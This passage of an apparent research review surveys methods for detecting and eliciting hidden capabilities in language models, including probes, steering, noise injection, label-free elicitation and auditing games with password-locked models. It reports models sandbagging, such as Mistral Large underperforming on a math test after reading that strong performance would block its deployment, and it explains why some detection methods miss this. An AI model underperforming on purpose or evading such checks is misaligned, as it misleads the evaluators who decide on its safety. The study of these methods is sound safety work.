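$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two scores add up to one. A probe could meet this condition by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower score toward zero.

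| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy, which requires known answers. They also describe a way to identify the true group without known answers, in principle, by using statements that combine two claims with "and".

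Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their tendency to favor one option over the other. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the correct answers that CCS didn't find.

A more relevant test for an evaluator put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The model seems to have known better than it answered, though the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers. Burns and colleagues found that models behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers.

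"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" states two conditions for contrast-consistent search (CCS) to work. The model must be able to judge whether a statement is true, and it must actually do so as it reads the statement. A sandbagging model might not meet the second condition, and the paper does not test CCS on models that deliberately lie.

### Other features that fit the loss

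CCS assumes that few things in a model besides truth behave consistently under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. It could score "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for the rest. The loss would be zero because each question's two scores add up to one and are confident, even though they have nothing to do with which answer is right.

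The proof shows that such probes exist, but a weighted sum of activations may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

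In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt did not give Alice's opinion on the final question. It only explained that she always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

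The same difficulty arose when ICM was used to find a preference for poems about the sun. It failed because the concept the researchers wanted was not the most salient one.

Burns suggested in a follow-up essay that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could find them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many different people, including political groups, cultures and celebrities, would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs would be consistent under negation.

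Another reply is to clean up the activations further. Because the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes the activations within clusters of similar examples to remove distracting features. This could remove the effect of a stray "Banana", but it is harder to see how it would separate what a model knows from what it expects a character like Alice to say.

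Burns and colleagues had some evidence that CCS found something general. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, about as well as probes trained on each task directly. A probe for "Banana" wouldn't transfer like that. An evaluator could run the same check by training CCS on one subject and testing it on another with known answers, but this would provide little evidence about whether the probe still tracks truth on questions nobody can answer.

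### Answers that a model never gives

With labels, there is better evidence that models represent answers they don't state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

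$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}.$$

The researchers can score a model's answers from outside, using the probabilities the model gives to its words, or from inside, using an answer probe on its activations. They count it as evidence of hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than every outside score they tried.

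For example, one question for Gemma, a Google model, was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Of six possible answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by probability put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe, which reads Gemma's activations, did so in all eight.

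The probe beat the outside scores for every model and every kind of fact. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best outside score, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

The researchers also had each model answer every question 1,000 times. For 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

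Training and testing the probe both relied on known answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on a separate set of about 2,000 questions about the same four kinds of fact. They mostly used questions the model already answered correctly, and paired its correct answer with a wrong one. Another language model graded the test answers by comparing them with the known answer. An evaluator testing for classified knowledge would have no such questions or answers, though a probe trained on open questions in the same field might also work on classified ones.

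Some of this knowledge may be less hidden than it seems. The researchers used only one wording for each question, and another might have produced the missing answers. Asking the model whether an answer was true also ranked answers better than the probabilities the model assigned to them, in every case, and this requires only a prompt, with no access to activations.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a clearer example of an apparently hidden ability with a simple explanation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether conclusions followed from their premises. It always answered yes, which was correct exactly half the time. Yet a probe trained on other kinds of argument separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. The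 model's preference for yes was stronger when the conclusion was valid, but it was never weak enough for the model to answer no. Moving the cutoff between yes and no would have recovered much of the ability without a probe.

Researchers also disagree about whether answer probes detect anything specific to the model they are trained on. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes trained on one model's activations. Such predictors may mostly learn which questions are hard. The paper also describes work in which a model's activations looked the same whether the model recalled a false fact or a true one, so an answer probe can't correct a mistake the model has learned as fact.

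Probes may also be less useful for tasks that require reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports earlier findings that a probe could predict, before a model began its answer, whether the model would get a trivia question right, but that math questions were harder to predict. If a model has to work out an answer step by step, its activations may not represent the answer until it has completed those steps.

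### Biological models trained without hazardous data

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model, trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, to make it less useful for causing harm. The model initially did poorly on tests about such viruses.

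Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used probes to test whether the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 contained relevant information about viruses anyway. One probe predicted how mutations affect viral proteins. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That was about as good as predictions from a protein model trained on data that included viruses. Another probe predicted how dangerous different influenza strains are to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46.

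To check that the correlations didn't come entirely from the probes, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 53% higher than Llama's for mutations and 77% higher for influenza, which puts Llama's at about 0.10 and 0.26. So a fair share of the result doesn't depend on biological training, and could come from patterns in the sequences that a probe can find using the activations of almost any large network.

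The remainder suggests that some related data stayed in the training set after the hazardous data was left out. *ViroBench* (2026) similarly found that a DNA model trained without viral sequences was competitive at classifying viruses, and suggests that the model learned from viral remnants in host genomes. But a simple search for similar sequences beat some models, so classifying viruses doesn't always require a deep understanding of them.

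An evaluator short of data would have difficulty using this method, because Wei and colleagues needed measurements from the sensitive domain itself. They trained the mutation probe on 5,600 laboratory results. They trained the influenza probe on only 37, but even those required experiments, and they had another 332 results to test it on. They say that the correlations are modest and don't show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

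Probes on biological models have defensive uses too. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses them to detect antibiotic resistance in environmental DNA samples. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish viral proteins from cellular ones much better than the models' output probabilities could, even when both kinds came from the same host.

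### Probes for holding back

A deception probe needs no labelled hazardous data because it is trained only to detect whether the model is being honest. The investigators in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game used such probes in the first phase, before they could train the models. They told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true or false statements about the world, and trained a probe to distinguish the honest condition from the dishonest one. Then they ran the probe on the models' test answers and averaged its scores over each answer.

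The probe worked well on Cedar, the model that sandbagged on many kinds of task, and gave it clearly higher scores than the benign comparison model on many of the tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores fell when they gave it the password. The difference remained when they controlled for whether Cedar had answered correctly, so the probe wasn't just detecting mistakes. Tic-tac-toe was an odd exception, where the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

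On Oak, which sandbagged only on capture-the-flag exercises, the final-layer probe responded in ways the investigators couldn't interpret. The probe's scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. This may be because a model can fail these exercises without saying anything false, for instance by using a tool badly. The team that prepared the models chose the exercises partly because they expected this to make deception probes less useful.

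The probe also gave false alarms on benign models. It responded to a harmless but unusual writing style that the other team had trained into Baobab. Maple's scores were high compared with the small set of ordinary conversations the investigators used as a baseline, but not compared with a larger, more varied set the researchers tried after the game. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also found that deception probes can become unreliable when the text differs from their training data.

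The investigators had one useful way to catch bad probes, which was to instruct each model to sandbag and check whether the probe's score rose as the model's performance fell. The score didn't rise on Oak, so they rightly ignored that probe. But they didn't much trust even the probes that passed this check. They put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at only 25% and named it as the one model that should be deployed.

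Taylor and colleagues consider probes arguably the most successful method of that phase, but the final game had only two sandbagging models, too few to estimate how often probes would work. It is also unclear what the probe detected in Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model and may not have represented itself as deceiving anyone. Even a correct alarm would have shown only that Cedar was holding something back, and the investigators would still have had to find out how well it could do the task.

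### Why a represented answer is weaker evidence than a completed task

A model that breaks into a practice computer network it has never seen can break into at least some networks. A successful answer probe is weaker evidence of a capability, partly because the probe has been trained too. Activations contain a lot of information about the input, and a probe with enough labeled examples can combine it in ways the model never does. For example, Karvonen's chess probes got most squares right even on an untrained model.

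A model's activations may also contain information that the model fails to use. The chess model Maia-2 represented the relevant concepts even when it blundered. Similarly, finding concepts from virology or computer security in a language model would show that it had learned about the subject, as most large models have, but not that it could use this knowledge.

Recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among each model's 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the list, but someone who could supply it wouldn't need the model. Ranking is more worrying when candidates are easy to generate and hard to judge, because choosing the best one may then be most of the task.

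Most dangerous tasks also take many steps. Suppose a model represents the right choice 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, and its errors are independent. Even if it always acted on what it represented, it would make no mistakes in only about 12% of attempts. A model that could notice and correct its mistakes would do better, but a probe trained on separate questions doesn't test for that.

A strong probe result is a good reason to doubt a low test score, especially if the probe does much better than the same kind of probe on an unrelated model. To find out whether the model can also use the information the probe detects, evaluators need to change the activations and see whether the model's answers improve.

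## Can changing a model's internals bring the capability out?

If a model completes a dangerous task after an evaluator changes its activations, it has demonstrated the capability, provided the change did not contain the solution.

Changing a model's internals might supply the answer instead of bringing out an ability the model already had. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) describes work from 2022 in which researchers trained vectors that made an otherwise unchanged model reproduce particular sentences almost perfectly. A vector trained on the answer to a dangerous question could work the same way, and the model's success would then be no evidence of its ability. Success is better evidence if the change is too simple to contain an answer, or if the same change also works on problems that weren't used to choose it.

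### Steering with contrasting prompts

Steering vectors often come from two sets of prompts. In *Learning to Ponder* (2025), one set encourages step-by-step reasoning and the other leads to direct answers. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^-).$$

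Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$, and the plus and minus signs mark the two sets. When the model works on a new problem, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to that layer's activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In a toy layer with three activations, averages of (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3) give the vector (1, 0, −2). A strength of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 1 from the third.

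An evaluator can compute the vector without correct answers. For example, they could ask the model each dangerous question twice, once telling it to answer as an expert and once as a beginner. But if neither request brings out the hidden skill, the vector may capture only a difference in tone. Karvonen avoided this problem in chess by contrasting real games by strong and weak players, but the evaluator lacks that kind of data. The evaluator also has to choose a layer and a strength, normally by trying several and scoring the results.

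Steering is also inconsistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes it as effective on average, but variable from one input to the next and unreliable for many behaviors.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al.) compared steering with other methods on models with deliberately hidden capabilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden performance but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked for the models that had been made harder to unlock. Steering also did much worse than fine-tuning on the chess model Maia-2.

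### Steering base models into reasoning

Steering has done better at getting models to reason through math problems. "Thinking" models are base models that have had extra training in reasoning at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from this extra training. They sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering vector for each type.

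The base model then worked on new problems with the thinking model running alongside it. The researchers intervened only where the two models predicted different next tokens, using the thinking model's activations to choose which vector to add. This raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH-500 from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for its thinking version.

Steering closed about 76% of the gap across four pairs in which the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% across four pairs in which it was trained on another model's demonstrations. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while demonstrations can teach it new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% figure could also reflect weaknesses in how they trained the steering vectors.

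The vectors are unlikely to have contained the answers. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the researchers used the same few vectors for every problem and steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the base model did worse than with no steering.

Even so, an evaluator couldn't use this method to look for an unknown skill. The vectors were trained to reproduce the thinking model's text, and the thinking model determined when they were applied. The method therefore needs a second model that already has the skill, and that model may account for some of the success.

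*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that vectors computed directly from activations failed to make a base model backtrack, that is, abandon one line of reasoning and try another. One vector came from the base model and the other from its reasoning version. They pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction), and both made the reasoning model backtrack. The base model apparently represents something relevant to backtracking that it hasn't learned to use.

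### Vectors trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning can also find a steering vector, by adjusting only the vector and leaving the model's parameters fixed. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that this matched full reinforcement learning on standard math benchmarks, and presents the result as support for the view that such training amplifies skills the model already has.

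Some of these vectors' effects are quite modest. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that the vector in the last layer mostly affected the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Presumably a model that begins with "Step" is more likely to work through the problem. A prompt might have much the same effect, if the evaluator thought of it.

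Those studies used correct answers to compute the reward. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) instead used a majority vote among the model's own answers, as Zuo and colleagues had done when training whole models. They trained one vector for each of 28 layers, or 100,352 numbers in total. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 45.9% to 76.7%, almost the same as the 77.0% from training all its parameters. The same vectors raised its score on 4,500 other math problems from 46.3% to 70.9%, so they had not just stored answers to the training problems.

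A majority vote among the untrained model's answers already scored 73.4% on MATH-500, so an evaluator could have obtained most of the improvement without steering. On three sets of questions about images, steering a related model added only about four to six points.

Vakada and colleagues also give a condition under which the vote is reliable. Suppose that the correct answer is the model's most likely one and leads the next by a margin $\Delta$. With $K$ possible answers and $G$ attempts, the chance that the vote picks a wrong answer is at most

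$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}.$$

With five possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 256 attempts lower this limit to about 2.4%. But the guarantee doesn't apply if a wrong answer leads, as will often happen when a model is sandbagging.

### Searching without a target

All of these methods require the evaluator to know what to steer toward. A search method from 2024 does not. It looks for a small change at an early layer that has the largest possible effect on a later one. For a single prompt, a simple version of the search solves

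$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R} \;\sum_t \big\lVert z_t(v) - z_t(0) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t(v)$ is the later layer's activations at token $t$ with the vector $v$ added, and $z_t(0)$ is the same without it. The length $R$ stays fixed because a large enough change would have a big effect just by turning the output into gibberish. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and someone then reads what the model writes with each.

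In one test, the prompt gave a small Qwen base model an example arithmetic problem with its answer but no steps, followed by a similar problem to solve. The model got 11% of such problems right. From one prompt, the search produced 32 vectors, seven of which made the model reason step by step. One of the seven raised accuracy to 63% on versions of the problem with different numbers. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the model's answer.

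The search suits an evaluator without training data very well because it needs only one prompt and no answers. The formula doesn't refer to a correct answer, so the vector is very unlikely to have learned one from it.

The hard part is recognizing a dangerous skill among the results. Anyone can see that a model has started to show its working, and a program can check the arithmetic. When a program can grade the task, the evaluator can try every vector and keep the best. But if a vector made a model write a longer and more confident plan for a weapon, the evaluator would have to know whether the plan would work, which would require the missing grader.

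The search also seems to find conspicuous behaviors more easily than subtle ones. Its developer trained a model to say it loved cheese when a problem contained certain numbers, and to repeat a hostile phrase when it contained others. The search found vectors for both behaviors, but never found one for a model trained to confuse addition with multiplication when a problem contained a particular pair of numbers. A sound technical plan and a subtly flawed one may look just as similar on the surface.

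A steered model can also get worse at the task. One vector made a chat model treat every ambiguous question as being about the video game Minecraft. When the developer asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model gave a method that doesn't work in the game, although the unsteered model could give the right one. An evaluator could therefore find a vector that produces the right behavior and still underestimate the model's skill.

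A large number of steering vectors doesn't mean that a model has many skills. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a forum post from 2024, describes finding one vector by search and then constructing hundreds more at right angles to it. They all had much the same effect of making the model write code.

Looking for sandbagging may be easier than looking for the skill itself. After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some of the most active features related to hedging, refusal and programming errors. The researchers suggest suppressing such features to see whether performance improves. An improvement would be better evidence of sandbagging than the features' presence alone, which could easily lead testers to suspect a model that isn't sandbagging.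 The most active feature in the original Llama model was about declining unethical requests, even though the model hadn't explicitly refused anything in the tests.

### Adding noise

Evaluators can use noise injection without looking for any particular feature or behavior. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to models' parameters. They reasoned that this random damage should almost never make an ordinary model much better, but that in a sandbagging model it might disrupt whatever is holding performance down while leaving much of the skill intact.

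They increased the noise in 100 small steps and repeated the process with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated an improvement ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $m$ is the best accuracy at any noise level and $b$ is the accuracy without noise. If a model scores 40% normally and 60% at its best noise level, the ratio is 1.5.

Random noise can't contain the solution to a task, and the evaluator adds at most nine bits of information by picking the best of about 500 noisy copies of the model. So if the improvement is real, the model almost certainly had the ability already.

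The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how the same model does on the same test without the cause of its underperformance.

| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction in the prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Instruction in the prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
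| DeepSeek Math 7B | Grade-school math | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | Grade-school math | Incentive to do badly | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because nobody told the model to underperform. While looking through files for a math test, it found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems, while two copies with noise added got all 30 right. The original model's written reasoning mentioned the risk to its deployment, but the two copies ignored the note.

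Some of the other ratios are harder to interpret because the prompts told models to get most of the questions wrong, and a model that does so may score below chance. If it gets only 5% of four-choice questions right, noise that makes it guess at random will raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 5, without recovering any skill. Guessing can't explain the improvements on math problems, which aren't multiple-choice.

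Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect sandbagging from the ratio. It was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't seen, but most of its examples were models that had been told to underperform. They warn that adding noise may work less well on harder tasks, where the skill itself could be as fragile as the sandbagging.

### Why the ratio cannot classify a single model

Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection on their own models after the auditing game. Models they had only prompted to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2. For Cedar and Oak, which had learned to imitate a weaker model, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were performing well.

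The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was probably not due to chance ($p = 0.018$), but individual results varied by more than that, about 0.116 for the sandbagged tasks and 0.076 for the others. If the results roughly follow bell curves with these spreads, an evaluator who calls anything above the midpoint of 1.066 sandbagging would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the rest. An evaluator with one model and one dangerous task would therefore learn very little from a ratio of 1.09.

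Taking the best of many scores also pushes the ratio above 1 by luck. If a model solves half of 78 exercises on average, the best of 20 independent attempts at the whole set will typically be about 11 percentage points above its average, which gives a ratio of 1.2. Scores on the same exercises aren't fully independent, so the real effect will be smaller, but even a small effect could hide a difference of 0.056.

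Modest sandbagging can't produce a large ratio. If a model could score 60% but deliberately scores 50%, recovering its full ability gives a ratio of only 1.2. Oak was hiding 13 percentage points on its capture-the-flag exercises. More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but Taylor and colleagues note that this is expensive for long tasks, since every noise level and every set of random numbers requires rerunning the exercises.

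With noise injection, the evaluator doesn't need to write demonstrations, but still needs test questions and a way to grade the answers. With enough questions, the evaluator can retest the best-scoring noisy copy on ones it hasn't seen. If the copy still outperforms the original model, the model has the capability, whether or not it was sandbagging.

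## How would an evaluator know that a label-free method had failed?

Evaluators use label-free methods when nobody can supply the correct answers, so they can't measure how accurate the resulting labels are. A method that labels examples by the wrong concept still produces a complete set of labels, and they may well be consistent and confident. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), label accuracy peaked and then declined on both the blog posts (from about 65% to 60%) and the chatbot responses. They could detect the decline only because they had the correct answers.

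A label-free method can fail without the evaluator noticing, which Canavan and colleagues call a silent failure. Their example is a label-free method used to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could check the method against real cases, so it might seem to work until something went badly wrong. To see what could cause such failures, they built datasets with known answers and withheld the answers from the methods during training.

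### Tests with the answers held back

Each method could use unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of a much easier task, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The model had to judge statements as true or false without writing out any reasoning.

Some methods used only prompts, including one that feeds the model's earlier judgments back to it as examples. Others used probes, including contrast-consistent search (CCS) and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes the difference in activations between the "Yes" and "No" versions of each statement and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. The researchers also trained a probe on labeled comparisons of numbers, hoping it would generalize to harder statements.

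The probes had two kinds of help that a real evaluator couldn't give, because both require knowing the correct answers. They used the layer where CCS did best on math problems, and a label-free probe's scores were reversed if that made them more accurate.

### When something stands out more than the truth

In one test, researchers gave a model two solutions to a grade-school math problem and had it choose the correct one. They then added an irrelevant feature to the problem at random. In one version, a professor endorsed one of the answers. In the others, one solution had extra punctuation or an unusual tense. The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the unusual tense.

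Another test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt was a plain question about whether each statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments in a set of online comments, most methods' predictions tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

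Canavan and colleagues didn't test dangerous tasks, but the same failure seems plausible there. A laboratory protocol can look professional and still not work. If a professional style is more salient to the model than correctness, a label-free method may sort protocols by style. An evaluator who can't tell which protocols work would have trouble noticing.

### When nearly all the examples are alike

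Like CCS, the PCA probe first subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" and "No" versions. If every statement in the training set is false, every "Yes" version is wrong and every "No" version is right, so in both methods the subtraction could remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

On the math problems, training only on correct solutions made both probes significantly worse, as expected. To the researchers' surprise, the probes did as well as before or better when trained only on wrong solutions.

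The results were worse on a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of ten computer commands from malicious ones. AUC measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones (guessing gives 0.5). When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75. It doesn't use the task's training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

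*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that performance was already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, partly because of salient features such as length. The task may even have been easier than it should have been, because a weaker model had written some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could have gained some accuracy by recognizing that model's work.

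In a dangerous-capability test, the rare examples would probably be the successful answers. The math result with only wrong solutions is mildly encouraging, though nobody has explained it. But even a fairly good ranking is of little use when successes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposed answers work and a method ranks them with an AUC of 0.75, about 250 failures will rank above each success on average.

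### When there is no answer to find

A method should be less confident about questions that the model can't answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and intermediate scores to opinions.

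The researchers measured this with the relative confidence

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for math, $P$ is the set of scores for politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose the math scores have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 1, and the averages are equal. $R$ is then 80%. If the two averages are 4 apart, so that the method is mostly telling math from politics, $R$ falls to 31%.

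Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some judged the math well, with an AUC above 0.8. Some of the worst methods had learned to distinguish math from politics. The prompting method that reuses the model's judgments marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The analogous case in an evaluation is a question beyond the model's ability. A label-free method might still give some of the proposed answers high scores, and the evaluator could mistake those scores for evidence that the model knows the answer.

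### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining many probes, since if each finds some salient feature, at least one might find the truth. They built groups of 128 or 256 probes, adding one at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the group on at least half of the examples. This relies on the group already leaning toward the truth. If it leans toward political opinion, new probes will be reversed to match it.

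They also tried combining label-free training with easy labeled data, hoping the easy task would rule out irrelevant features. In one version, they trained a single probe on both at once. In another, they weighted each probe in a group by how well it did on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with an AUC of 0.6.

Neither approach was reliable. Groups of PCA probes were the only method that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but they did not solve the similar problem with the online comments. Normalizing activations within clusters of similar examples, an earlier proposal for removing distractions, made no appreciable difference when the distraction was the professor's opinion.

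The study did not test several methods an evaluator might use, including fine-tuning or training on a weaker model's labels, and it replaced ICM with a prompting method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. It also did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Some of the data was artificial, especially the mixture of math and politics. Another method might therefore pass, but an evaluator would need a way to check whether it had.

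### Rehearsing on a harmless task

An evaluator can rehearse on a harmless task with known answers. A colleague withholds the answers while the evaluator makes every decision the real test would require, including how to word the prompt and when to stop training. They then compare the results with the answers. If the real test uses secret questions about nuclear weapons, the rehearsal might use equally difficult questions about civilian reactors.

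An evaluator can't easily tell whether a rehearsal is as difficult as the dangerous task, since Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty poorly predict what is difficult for a model. The math experiments also show that matching difficulty isn't enough. Every version used the same problems, yet most methods performed about the same with an unusual tense and much worse with a professor's opinion. A rehearsal would need to contain the same kinds of distraction as the dangerous task, and the evaluator may not know what they are. A model that sandbags only on dangerous questions could also do well in the rehearsal.

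Some checks don't require correct answers, so an evaluator can run them on the dangerous questions themselves. One is to add a professor's opinion to the questions at random and see how often the labels follow it. Another is to mix in unanswerable questions and calculate $R$. These checks can expose a method that is easily distracted or overconfident, but a method could pass both and still be following some feature nobody thought to test.

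Another easy check is to repeat the training from different random starting points. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes in each experiment. When the prompt only implied the character Alice's opinion, the probes disagreed with one another. That disagreement could have warned an evaluator who had no answers, but it would not have shown which probes were right. When the prompt stated her opinion outright, most of the probes followed it, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Farquhar and colleagues also found that unimportant details of the prompt changed the results, and they knew of no principled way to choose the best wording.

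### Planting a hidden capability

Evaluators can also test their methods on a model in which someone has planted a hidden capability, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models. Whoever planted the capability knows the right answer and can check whether the evaluator, who doesn't know it, found the capability.

In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, a password had to raise a sandbagging model's score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more, without containing any help with the task. The rules also barred benign models from scoring more than 5 points below the models they came from, because nobody had a reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability.

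The outcome depended heavily on how much effort went into hiding the capability. In a practice round with simpler models, the investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones. In the final game, the other team tried hard to mislead the investigators, who did much worse. They suspected a copy of their own benign comparison model that had been made to look larger, because they expected a larger model to be more capable. Passing a test with easy planted cases is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would catch harder ones.

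Planting can also leave traces that a natural capability would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a particular word. It compared their activations with those of the original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

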